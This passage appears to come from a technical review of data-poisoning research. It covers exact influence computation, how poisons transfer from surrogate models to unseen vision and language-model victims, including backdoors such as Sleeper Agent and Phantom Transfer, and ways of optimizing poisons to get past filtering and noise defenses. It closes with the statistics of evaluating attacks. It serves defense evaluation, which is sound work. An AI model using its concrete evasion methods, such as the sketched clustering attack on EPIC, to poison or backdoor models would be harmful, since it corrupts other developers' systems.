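The approximations described so far all evaluate influence at the end of training. *MAGIC* instead computes the exact influence of an example's weight, which is a metagradient, by using REPLAY to go back through every training step. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained models many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training data, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. On CIFAR-10 the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

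Part of the gap arises because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed every random choice and predicted the behavior of one particular model, while the older methods aim to predict the average over many seeds. Still, *MAGIC*'s accuracy over a complete run shows that the limit Schioppa and colleagues found is not universal. They had computed influence at the starting checkpoint, without accounting for the training steps that followed. *MAGIC* accounts for every step and uses training procedures smooth enough for a linear prediction to hold. When a procedure was not smooth, Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix the problem by training for a few hundred steps first and starting the calculation from the resulting model. The calculation then leaves out the influence of any data the model saw in those steps.

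*MAGIC*, the exact method, can also be faster than EK-FAC, the approximation. For a single test image on CIFAR-10, *MAGIC* took three to five times as long as training the model, or 15 minutes on one graphics card, and EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower. EK-FAC is faster when there are many targets, because *MAGIC* needs a new pass through training for each one, while the time for EK-FAC stays about the same. Many poisoning attacks have one target, so the usual reason for preferring the approximation, its speed, doesn't apply to them.

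These tests removed random examples rather than editing them. The same calculation gives the gradient with respect to pixels, but a linear prediction gets worse as the change grows, as it did for the slope. *MAGIC*'s predictions became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data.

The scores of individual examples also depend on the random seed. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) applied *MAGIC* to a language model fine-tuned on 236 short texts, half of them Wikipedia passages about animal welfare. With five different data orders, the ten texts with the most influence on questions about animal welfare always came from the Wikipedia half, but the order affected which texts made the top ten.

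## How do attackers cope with a victim model they have never seen?

An attacker who posts poisoned images online usually doesn't know who will train on them or which network they will use. The attacker's objective then has to cover every choice the victim might make. If $a$ is the victim's architecture, $h$ the hyperparameters (such as the learning rate and the number of epochs) and $s$ the random seed, the attacker wants

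$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{a,\,h,\,s}\Big[\, L_{\text{adv}}\big(T_{a,h}(D \cup D_p^{\delta};\, s)\big) \Big].$$

An attacker who knows the victim's pipeline has to average only over $s$. Geiping and colleagues warn that even then, one poisoned dataset may work in some training runs and fail in others. Nobody knows how likely each architecture and setting is, so in practice attackers replace the average with a few surrogates that they have enough compute to train.

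An attacker who relies on a surrogate can misjudge the victim for two reasons. The surrogate has different weights and perhaps a different architecture, so attackers use ensembles of surrogates. It has also trained on clean data, while the victim will train on the poisons, which change how its weights develop during training. Attackers therefore retrain the surrogates on the poisons.

### Several surrogates at once

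With $S$ surrogates, an attacker using gradient matching can minimize the average mismatch between the poison gradient and the attack gradient:

$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{B}_i(\delta).$$

As with MetaPoison's 24 staggered surrogates, a pixel change then counts for little unless it works on several networks.

Geiping and colleagues tested ensembles on the Schwarzschild and colleagues benchmark with a 1% budget. Each column in the table represents a different victim architecture.

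| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding three more copies of ResNet-18 helped against other ResNet-18s but not against VGG11. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 may have transferred so badly to VGG11 because this older design lacks the shortcut connections between layers that the other two share. The mixed ensemble was only slightly larger than the ensemble of four but succeeded five times as often against VGG11, so the variety of the surrogates mattered much more than their number.

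However, the mixed ensemble included two VGG11 networks, so the 35% doesn't measure success against an unseen architecture. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) measured that in *Sleeper Agent*, using a backdoor attack based on gradient matching. For each victim, they crafted poisons on two ensembles, one of six networks that included the victim's architecture and one of four networks that didn't. Leaving out the victim's architecture lowered the success rate from 85% to 55% on VGG11, from 67% to 42% on MobileNet-V2, and from 68% to 63% on ResNet-18. Part of the drop could come from using fewer networks.

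A varied ensemble still did much better against an unseen architecture than a single surrogate. Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded 32% of the time on VGG11 and 29% on MobileNet-V2, even though that surrogate was retrained and the ensembles were not. Transfer also depended on direction, as poisons crafted on a single VGG11, the weaker network, succeeded 57% of the time against ResNet-18.

Geiping and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose architecture and training procedure they could not see. They poisoned 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a large bound of 32, then uploaded the dataset and had the service train five models. The attacker's label was the top prediction for the target image in one model and among the top five in all of them. By the usual definition of success, the attack failed four times out of five, although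 the poisons affected every model. The experiment used only one target image.

### Retraining on the poisons

The attacker in *Sleeper Agent* wants a small colored patch to make the victim mistake one class for another, using clean-label poisons that never show the patch. The attack gradient comes from many patched images of the source class, so that the backdoor will work on new images too. On CIFAR-10, the attack runs as follows:

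1. Train a surrogate on clean data.
2. From the class that the attacker wants the victim to predict, choose the 500 images with the largest training gradients.
3. Change their pixels over 50 steps of gradient matching.
4. Retrain the surrogate with the current poisons in the training data, and compute both gradients at its new weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the poisons have had 250 steps, with four retrainings in between.

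Ordinary gradient matching computes all its gradients at the weights $\theta_c$ of a clean network. Retraining replaces these with $\theta^*(\delta_r)$, the weights that result from training on the current poisons $\delta_r$. The attacker can then see which patched images the current poisons fail to flip to the class the attacker wants. Those images dominate the attack gradient, because an image that the network already puts in that class with high confidence has a gradient close to zero.

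But the weights stay fixed during each block of 50 steps, so the search still ignores how they would respond to the next change in the poisons. It could settle on poisons whose gradients match well at the weights those poisons produce, even though training on different poisons would have produced weights that serve the attacker better. Retraining updates the weights at which the attacker computes the gradient, but it does not add the missing metagradient terms.

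Souri and colleagues measured the effects of retraining and image selection separately. With neither, the attack succeeded 34% of the time against ResNet-18. Retraining alone raised this to 59%, selection alone to 63%, and the two together to 85%. The standard errors are around five or six percentage points, so each technique clearly helps, but the results don't show which helps more. Selection takes almost no computing because it needs only one gradient per candidate image, but the attacker must be free to choose which images to alter.

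Retraining takes up most of the computing. In these experiments a surrogate trained for 40 epochs and a victim for 80, so every training or retraining of a surrogate costs half a training-run equivalent. The poison updates add less than a tenth of a run per surrogate. All the attacks in this table used image selection, and both surrogates and victims were ResNet-18s:

| Surrogates | Retrainings of each | Cost in victim training runs | Success |
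|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 71% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 86% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 88% |

When the attacker knows the architecture, retraining one surrogate four times seems to be the best use of computing. Using four surrogates instead of one takes four times as much computing in this case, and the gain of three points is smaller than the standard error.

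The best choice changes when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture. Against VGG11, four clean networks of other architectures reached 55% attack success with computing equal to about two training runs, while the retrained ResNet-18 reached 32% with 2.5. Souri and colleagues did not report results for retraining an ensemble of mixed architectures, so these figures may understate what such an attacker could do.

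On ImageNet, the attacker can download the first surrogate. Two retrainings doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%, but each one takes as much computing as training a victim. Retraining therefore uses up much of the computing that gradient matching saves, though the attack still takes far less than an exact one.

### Small surrogates for large victims

If the victim is a large language model, an attacker may lack the compute to train it even once, and would then want to craft the poisons on a much smaller model. Developers do something similar when they compare datasets by training small models on them, so there is evidence from ordinary data about whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

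*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared language models of several sizes, each trained on ten different datasets. Changing the dataset generally affected the losses of 57-million-parameter models in much the same way as those of the 760-million-parameter reference model, though the smaller models used only 1/175 of the computing. Models that used 1/370 of the computing matched the reference model less closely on two of the six tests.

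This agreement is not enough for an attacker, who uses the small model to search for data with an unusually strong effect. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select training data for a large one, the selected data always beat random data, but its advantage began to shrink once the small model used a quarter as much computing as the large one.

The way a small model is trained can also make its results misleading. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that slightly increasing a small model's learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Cutting the rate at least thirtyfold made the small model's ranking of 23 datasets agree closely with that of a carefully tuned model eight times its size. They argue that at very low learning rates, the ranking depends mostly on how well the training gradient aligns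 with the test-loss gradient, while at ordinary rates the curvature of the loss also matters. Gradient matching relies on the same first-order alignment. But a victim trains at an ordinary learning rate and doesn't tune its settings to help the attacker, so lowering the small model's rate may not work for poisons.

Both studies compared whole datasets, whereas a poisoner changes a tiny part of one. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It adapted gradient matching to text so that data owners could check whether a language model had trained on their data. The poisons train the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The researchers tried every pairing of surrogates and victims with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the poisons transferred between sizes.

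Larger surrogates worked better on the smallest victim, which had 135 million parameters. Bouaziz and colleagues measured success by the probability that a model not trained on the poisons would guess the secrets as well as the victim did, so a lower probability means a stronger effect. The probability was about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ with a surrogate the same size as the victim, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ with the middle one and $3 \times 10^{-11}$ with the largest.

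Size may not be the only reason, because the smallest surrogate also differed most from the victim in length of training. It had trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the larger surrogates on 20 billion, and the victim on 5 billion. All the models used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues do not expect the poisons to transfer automatically to a victim with a different one.

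Transfer was much weaker when Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, searched for the most effective combination of ready-made poisons. They chose ten sets of poisons using an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model and tested them on nine other language models, for three backdoors. The best selected set beat the best of ten random sets in 16 of 27 comparisons, when chance alone would give 13 or 14. On the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the selected sets were narrowly ahead for all three backdoors.

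Shortening the training run while keeping the same model worked better. Muhamed and colleagues used about 1,500 three-minute runs to learn which combinations were effective, then chose sets for 40-minute runs with more training data and more poisons. They tried ten of these sets at full length, and the best ones averaged a 69% success rate across the three backdoors. A random search using the same amount of computing reached 52%. An attacker who can get the victim's base model may therefore do better to shorten training than to switch to a different model.

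How well a poison transfers also depends on what the attacker uses the surrogate for. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attacker uses it only to choose which texts to poison. Three related transformer models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) worked as surrogates for one another, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, was generally a worse surrogate for them. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a teacher model generates the poisoned examples, which make other models favor a target such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. Datasets from two teachers worked on nearly all combinations of four student models and four targets. This doesn't show that subtle optimized poisons would transfer as widely, since those depend on the gradients of particular networks.

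### When poor transfer looks like a defense

Attacks crafted on a single ResNet-18 succeeded only 8% of the time against an undefended VGG11. If a developer had tested a new training method on VGG11 with only those poisons, that low rate would have looked like strong protection. A simple check is to train the same architecture on the same poisons without the defense. If the attack fails there too, the test can't show whether the defense works.

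Even when a poison passes this check, the surrogate may still differ from the victim because it trained without the defense. Souri and colleagues tested their poisons against spectral signatures, a filter that removes examples whose internal features stand out in a particular direction. The filter cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 37% and lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. It works against these poisons, but they came from surrogates trained on unfiltered data, so the attack was not adaptive.

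An evaluator should therefore also attack the defended pipeline with full knowledge of the architecture, the hyperparameters and the defense, leaving only the random seed unknown. A test with an unseen victim is still useful for estimating the risk from outsiders, who may know little of this. An evaluator who can copy the victim exactly should try other surrogates as well, because in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, the surrogate closest in size to the smallest victim produced the weakest poisons against it.

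## How can an attack be optimized through a defense that has no gradient?

An evaluator who attacks a defended pipeline with full knowledge of it has to include the defense in the optimization. The metagradient combines the derivatives of every operation in training, so each operation must respond smoothly to small changes in its input, and many defenses contain an operation that doesn't.

A filter that discards examples gives each one a weight of 1 or 0. A small change to an example's pixels usually leaves the weight the same, so the weight's derivative is zero. At the threshold, the weight jumps and has no derivative. If the filter keeps a poison, the gradient shows how to make it more damaging, but doesn't indicate whether the next step will cross the threshold. Once the filter discards a poison, the gradient is zero, so the search can't use it to get the poison back through the filter.

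Defenses that choose cluster centers from the training examples cause the same difficulty, because an example either is a center or isn't. The outcome for each poison also depends on every other example in its class.

Gradient clipping is a smaller obstacle because an attacker can differentiate through it. Differentially private training shortens any gradient $g$ longer than a limit $C$, replacing it with $g \min(1, C/\|g\|)$. Above the limit, lengthening the gradient has no effect, but changing its direction still changes the update, so the attacker loses only the information about length.

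Fresh random noise leaves the derivatives intact. Each draw has an ordinary gradient, but the attacker doesn't know which noise the victim will draw.

### Substitutes for a threshold

Suppose a filter discards any point more than 1 unit from the center of its class, and a poisoned point at distance $d$ does damage equal to $d$ if the filter keeps it. The best distance is 1. If a search ignores the threshold and steps past 1, the filter discards the point, which then has no effect and no gradient.

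The evaluator can apply the real filter on the forward pass and use the slope of a smooth curve on the backward pass. Researchers who attack finished models call this backward pass differentiable approximation. A suitable curve is $\sigma((1-d)/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It falls from 1 to 0 around the threshold, and $\tau$ sets how gradually. If $w(d)$ is the real weight, 0 or 1, the search follows the slope

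$$w(d) - \frac{d}{\tau}\,\sigma(1-\sigma).$$

| Width $\tau$ | Distance where the search settles | Slope for a discarded poison at $d = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | −1.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.0000002 |

With the wide curve, the search can bring a discarded poison back, but it stops 18% short of the best attack. With the narrow curve, the search gets closer to the limit, but a discarded poison has almost no gradient to follow. An evaluator can start with a wide curve and narrow it during the search.

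This adds little computing if the filter uses only the raw data. A filter that uses the victim's own features or gradients needs a trained model each time the evaluator applies it, so keeping the filter up to date can require a training run per step.

In gradient-free search, the evaluator changes the poisons in a random direction, trains a model, and measures whether the attack improved. The earlier example has 3,072,000 pixel values, so even 1,000 random directions, each requiring a training run, give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.02. The method is more practical when there are few choices, as in Muhamed and colleagues' search for good combinations of ready-made poisons.

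Some evaluators adapt an attack using fixed rules instead of a search. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) defends text summarizers by finding training examples with unusually high influence and making the model unlearn them. It tests four adaptive strategies, including poisons with only moderate influence and poisons spread across batches. The defense restored 78–82% of the original behavior, compared with 85.3% under ordinary attacks. The small drop is encouraging, but four fixed strategies are a much weaker test than an optimized attack.

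### Penalties and constraints

An evaluator can also leave the filter out of the gradient and restrict the poisons to points the filter would keep, as Koh and colleagues did. Because the poisons move the filter's boundaries, their attack did far more damage when they re-fitted the filter during the search. Re-fitting takes little computing for a filter based on class centers.

Some boundaries are too complicated to write as a constraint, even when the attacker knows the rule. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, therefore used a penalty. Their attacker maximizes

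$$\alpha \, L_{\text{val}} - (1-\alpha)\, R,$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the victim's error on clean validation data, $R$ is the risk of detection, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Penalizing distance from the clean regression line would push the poisons onto the line, where they do little harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead multiply two losses, measured from copies of the line shifted up and down by the typical error $\sigma_r$ of the clean fit. For one poison at height $r$ above or below the clean line, this gives

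$$R = \tfrac14 \,(r^2 - \sigma_r^2)^2,$$

which is zero when the poison lies exactly one typical error away. Many honest points are just as far from the line, so the poison doesn't stand out.

The weight $\alpha$ is also a source of error. In an example where the two objectives had very different scales, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.6 moved the poisons abruptly from far outside the clean data to well inside it. Rescaling both objectives made the change gradual. An evaluator still has to try several weights, and each requires a separate attack. To limit the computation, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues estimated the gradients by truncated unrolling.

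The poisons were tested against three defenses: TRIM, which refits the model to the points it predicts best; SEVER, which removes points with outlying gradients; and the Huber loss, which limits the effect of large errors. When stealth had the most weight ($\alpha = 0.1$), most of the defenses made linear models less accurate than no defense. In one illustration, TRIM discarded several genuine points and none of the poisons. Results on neural networks were similar.

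The attacker in these tests did not know which defense the victim used. An attacker who did know could use the same poisons or find better ones, so an adaptive attack could do at least as much damage as in these tests. However, the stealthier poisons also did less damage to an undefended model, so a defense that increases the damage at $\alpha = 0.1$ may still leave the victim better off than an unrestrained attack would.

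### The untested attack on EPIC

EPIC, the defense by Yang and colleagues that drops examples with isolated gradients, is harder to include because it acts repeatedly during training. In its mildest version, for a run of 40 epochs, it works as follows:

1. Train normally for ten epochs.
2. In each class, use a greedy algorithm to choose the examples whose gradients best represent the rest. These centers make up 10% of the data.
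3. Assign every example to the center with the most similar gradient.
4. Discard each center that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train for two more epochs and return to step 2.

EPIC discarded training examples in 15 rounds during these 40-epoch runs. It cut the success rate of gradient matching from 25% to 2.7%, and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.9%.

Yang and colleagues write that an adaptive attacker would need effective poisons that form clusters. The attacker could craft poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training, but they say this makes the optimization "prohibitive" and may weaken the attack. The attacker could also choose the original images so that the poisons cluster. Yang and colleagues leave this second approach to future work, and their main experiments test neither.

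The cost can be estimated. EPIC discards a center only if it is alone, so a poison needs one close companion, not a large cluster. An evaluator could save a surrogate's weights $\theta_c$ at each of the 15 rounds and add a penalty to gradient matching:

$$R(\delta) = \sum_{c=1}^{15} \sum_{i} \min_{j \neq i} \big\| g_i(\theta_c) - g_j(\theta_c) \big\|.$$

Here $g_i$ is the training gradient of poison $i$, and the minimum is over the other poisons. The penalty is small when, at every round, each poison's gradient is similar to that of at least one other poison.

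Crafting gradient-matching poisons at one set of weights takes as much computation as 1 to 1.5 training runs of a 40-epoch victim. Crafting them at 15 sets takes as much as 15 to 23 runs. Training the surrogate once and retraining it four times as the poisons change adds five more. The total of 20 to 28 runs is below the 37 to 45 that the published counts imply for MetaPoison, an attack researchers have already run. Calling an approximate attack of this kind "prohibitive" therefore seems too strong.

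An attack that takes less computation may be possible if the attacker can add images as well as alter existing ones. Two copies of the same poison with the same label have identical gradients at every stage of training, so neither would be isolated. Removing duplicates would stop the simplest version of this attack, but perhaps not one with slightly altered copies.

These estimates cover only the computing. Yang and colleagues also say that poisons forced to resemble one another may be less effective. This is plausible, because the paired poisons would have to meet an additional requirement within the same perturbation bound, but only an experiment can show how much weaker they would be.

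### Does an attacker need every noise pattern?

In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), the same three researchers, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, also developed FRIENDS, a defense that adds noise to the training images instead of discarding any. After five epochs, FRIENDS computes for each image the largest perturbation that barely changes the network's predictions, and adds it for the rest of training. It also adds fresh random noise at every step, which in one version randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by 16 brightness levels.

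On 20 poisoned datasets, FRIENDS cut the success of gradient matching from 75% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%.

Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker could anticipate the fixed component. They argue that the random component is much harder to overcome, because an image of $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible noise patterns and the attacker must account for all of them. A 32-by-32-pixel image has more than $10^{308}$ possible patterns, even if the three color values of each pixel change together.

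But the attacker doesn't need a list of patterns. They need the average gradient over the noise, which they can estimate from a sample. If $g(\delta, \xi)$ is the gradient under noise $\xi$, and $V$ is its variance around the average $\bar g$, then the estimate from $m$ independent draws satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^{m} g(\delta, \xi_j) - \bar g \Big\|^2 = \frac{V}{m}.$$

The typical error from averaging $m$ draws is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the formula does not include the number of possible patterns. Suppose the random part of a single gradient is three times as large as the average gradient. The cosine similarity to the average gradient is then about 0.32 for one draw, 0.71 for nine draws averaged together, and 0.96 for 100.

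An exact attack takes six or seven training runs per step, and averaging over ten random draws raises that to 60 or 70. As with random seeds, the attacker can instead use one new draw at each step, which adds no runs and lets the errors partly cancel over the search. Gradient-matching attacks already handle random cropping and flipping this way.

Over 80 epochs, the victim network also trains on only about 80 noisy versions of each image, so a poison has to work on average over those versions, not over every possible noise pattern.

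Averaging cannot restore an effect that the noise has removed. Liu and colleagues believe that effective poisons rely on small, sharp features of the loss, which the noise smooths out. The noise in their tests was as large as the poison's perturbation bound. If the average gradient is close to zero everywhere, even an attacker who knows it exactly gains little from it. FRIENDS would then be a strong defense, but for a reason unrelated to the number of patterns.

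### Attacks with redrawn noise

The team that introduced gradient matching tested a counter-attack on a form of private training that clips gradients and adds random noise to them. This defense could push the success rate of ordinary poisons below 15% only by lowering accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In the counter-attack, the attacker knows the noise level, applies the same clipping and noise to the poison gradient, and draws new noise each time they evaluate the matching objective. The team judged this a good baseline counter-attack.

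A short calculation suggests why it could help. Let $a$ be the attack gradient, $g$ the poison gradient, $n$ the number of weights, and $s$ the size of the noise on each weight. In a large network, the noise is almost perpendicular to $a$, so the average cosine between $a$ and the noisy poison gradient is roughly

$$\frac{\langle a, g \rangle}{\|a\| \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + s^2 n}}.$$

The length of $g$ affects the cosine only when there is noise. A longer gradient then gives a higher cosine, so the search can raise the cosine by lengthening the poison gradient up to the clipping limit.

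This test does not show that formal privacy guarantees fail. The defense clipped each batch's overall gradient rather than each example's gradient, so the bound that Ma and colleagues proved for differentially private training does not apply to it.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on FRIENDS. They changed Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack based on gradient matching, so that its simulated image transformations included randomly drawn noise. In another version, they also added the fixed perturbations from earlier runs. Each result is an average over 24 poisoned datasets:

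| Noise the attacker anticipated | Success without FRIENDS | Success with FRIENDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 21.5% |
| Random | 80.3% | 31.1% |
| Random and fixed | 79.1% | 30.5% |

The test does not justify their conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot succeed. They base it on the differences being within the reported errors of eight to ten percentage points. If those are standard errors and the groups are independent, the result for random noise is compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 34. The attack also worked nearly a third of the time.

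The adapted poisons still worked about 80% of the time on undefended victims, so the lower rate with FRIENDS reflects the defense rather than a broken attack. This is moderate evidence that the noise removes much of the poison's effect. However, Liu and colleagues describe changing only the simulated transformations, and a stronger attack might also retrain its surrogates under FRIENDS. They also did not adapt gradient matching, the attack behind their 0% figure.

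It is not clear whether anyone has since run these missing attacks on EPIC or FRIENDS. *HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) used both as baselines for a new defense that adds noise chosen with influence functions. Comparing defenses on existing attacks can't show how EPIC would perform against poisons with paired gradients, or how FRIENDS would perform against poisons crafted on a surrogate trained with its noise.

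*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) cleans the training images with a diffusion model and reports that this makes the leading clean-label attacks ineffective. It interprets this result cautiously, calling current attacks weak and asking for research on a worst-case attacker who can still succeed against the defense.

### When the adapted poison no longer works

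An attack can get past a filter and still fail because the changes that hide the poison also make it harmless. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually complete measurements of this problem. Its filter protects models that learn from images paired with text. The filter uses fixed, pretrained encoders to compute six features, such as whether similar images have similar captions and how often a phrase recurs. It then ranks the examples in several ways and removes those that consistently come near the top. Ranking and thresholding give no useful gradient, but the attacker can test a poison against the features without training a victim model.

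Li and colleagues adapted three existing attacks. They changed the poisoned images to agree better with neighboring examples, gave the poisons two, four or eight alternative wordings, or did both. They trained three models on each version with the filter and three without it. The table shows some of the averages:

| Attack and adaptation | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Poisons the filter removed |
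|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 4.2% | 100% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 87.3% | 9.0% | 100% |
| BadCLIP++, changed images | 8.8% | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| BadCLIP++, both | 8.1% | 10.2% | 1% |
| MP-Nav, original | 94.3% | 0.7% | 100% |
| MP-Nav, changed images | 3.9% | 0.8% | 75% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9% | 16.5% | 12.7% |

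In the BadCLIP++ test with both adaptations, the filter missed 99% of the poisons. The attack's final success rate was only 10%, but it was just as low without the filter, so an evaluator who looked only at that rate might have wrongly credited the filter.

Li and colleagues argue that a small set of poisons needs a strong collective influence on training, and that this influence leaves traces in the data. On that view, hiding the traces weakens the attack. The results for changed images suggest a simpler explanation, that the changes themselves damage the attack whether or not they hide the poisons. Changing the images ruined BadCLIP++ even though the filter still caught 99.7% of the poisons.

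The attack may have weakened because of how the images were searched for. Li and colleagues optimized the images for agreement with their neighbors and kept them aligned with the target text, but they describe no term for how a model trained on the images would behave, so the search amounts to an outer problem without an inner one. A search that also measured the effect on a trained model might find images that are both effective and hard to detect, or it might show that none exist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that successful evasion always weakens the attack.

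Text-Guided Backdoor gives a counterexample. With two wordings, the filter missed most of the poisons and the attack kept its strength, so its success rate with the filter rose tenfold. But the result is noisy, because the success rate without the filter had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across training runs.

These distinctions depend on the column for success without the filter. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on backdoor defenses, found that many studies do not report how often the attack succeeds when there is no defense. After adapting an attack, the evaluator has to measure that rate again, because the original attack's rate no longer applies.

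## How many training runs does it take to know whether a poison works?

An attack success rate is an average over training runs that differ by chance, so an evaluator learns very little from training a single victim model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Overall accuracy averaged 94.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, but results on individual images varied far more. The networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%.

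These runs used no poisoned data. A targeted attack succeeds or fails on one image, so its outcome can change from run to run even when the victim model's accuracy looks stable.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and reported that it was surprisingly easy to find one that did much better or worse than average. A lucky seed's advantage mostly disappears on other test images. When Jordan picked the best quarter of runs on half of the test images, those runs beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. An evaluator who tries several versions of an attack and keeps the best therefore has to test it again on new seeds. Geiping and colleagues did this for gradient matching, tuning the attack on one set of seeds and measuring it on another.

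Measuring a backdoor's success rate also takes several training runs, even though an evaluator can put the trigger on a thousand test images and count the errors. All thousand results come from one model and depend on how well that model learned the trigger. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs and an evaluator trains three models, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations, or 25 points, either way.

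### Counting independent trials

Suppose that every trial uses a new target, new poisons and a new victim, and succeeds with probability $p$. If the attack fails in all $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that many failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
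| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |

A defense that stopped ten attacks out of ten could still let through one in four.

Comparing two success rates takes more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about this many trials in each arm of the comparison, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates:

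$$n \approx \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 50% one takes 20 trials per arm, but distinguishing 10% from 20% takes 199. If adapting an attack to a defense doubles its success rate from 10% to 20%, a test with ten or twenty trials will probably miss the difference.

### Why 80 runs can be worth 12

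Most evaluators train several victims on each set of poisons, and those runs are not independent. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the poisons for target $i$ work on a newly trained victim. With $n$ targets and $m$ victims for each, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{m}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ across targets, and $\sigma_S^2$ is the average variance across seeds for a single target. The variance across targets also includes luck in which images are poisoned, because evaluators usually draw new ones for each target. Training more victims reduces only the seed term.

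The within-target correlation is $\rho = \sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2)$. It is 0 if all targets are equally hard, and 1 if each target either always succumbs or never does. The $nm$ runs then carry as much information about the average as

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With ten targets, eight victims each and a correlation of 0.8, the 80 runs are worth about 12.

Geiping and colleagues used this design, with ten targets and eight victims, for their main CIFAR-10 experiments. They calculated standard errors from the ten target averages, which correctly treats the targets as the independent units. These errors reached almost 13 points, whereas the standard error from 80 independent trials could not exceed 5.6. Their result for an ensemble of eight networks, 79% with a standard error of 12, implies a correlation of about 0.8. Other results in the same paper imply values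 as low as 0.05, though ten targets are too few for a good estimate. The larger experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 900 target-label pairs, implies a correlation of at least 0.3, so 80 runs would give no more information than about 25 independent ones.

Errors of this size affect the ranking of attacks. On the six-layer network, gradient matching beat Bullseye Polytope 86% to 79%, a gap smaller than either standard error. Both attacks were tested on the same targets, so the comparison is more precise than it would appear from the separate errors, but we can't calculate how much more from the averages.

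### A hundred fixed scenarios

Schwarzschild and colleagues designed their benchmark partly because earlier papers had used so few trials. Two of the attacks they examined came from papers that used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained models. A third came from a paper that used ten trials on CIFAR-10.

The benchmark fixes 100 random scenarios, each with a target image, a class to poison and particular images to alter. Every attack faces the same scenarios, and in the training-from-scratch test, each set of poisons is tested on one newly trained victim model per architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues call 100 a compromise between thoroughness and practicality, since every trial requires retraining. For training from scratch on TinyImageNet, they cut the number to 25.

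They also tested whether the choice of classes matters. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time on random pairs of classes, but 80% on the pair its original paper mostly used. For Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, the rates were 88% and 83%. They conclude that success depends heavily on the pair. The difference for feature collision is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence, but the difference for Convex Polytope is only one standard error.

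A success rate measured over 100 scenarios is still quite uncertain. Poisons crafted with gradient matching on a ResNet-18 worked against MobileNet-V2 in 25% of scenarios in tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, and in 36% in tests by Geiping and colleagues. Chance could produce a gap of that size, although differences in their settings may have contributed.

### Multiplying the cost of the attack

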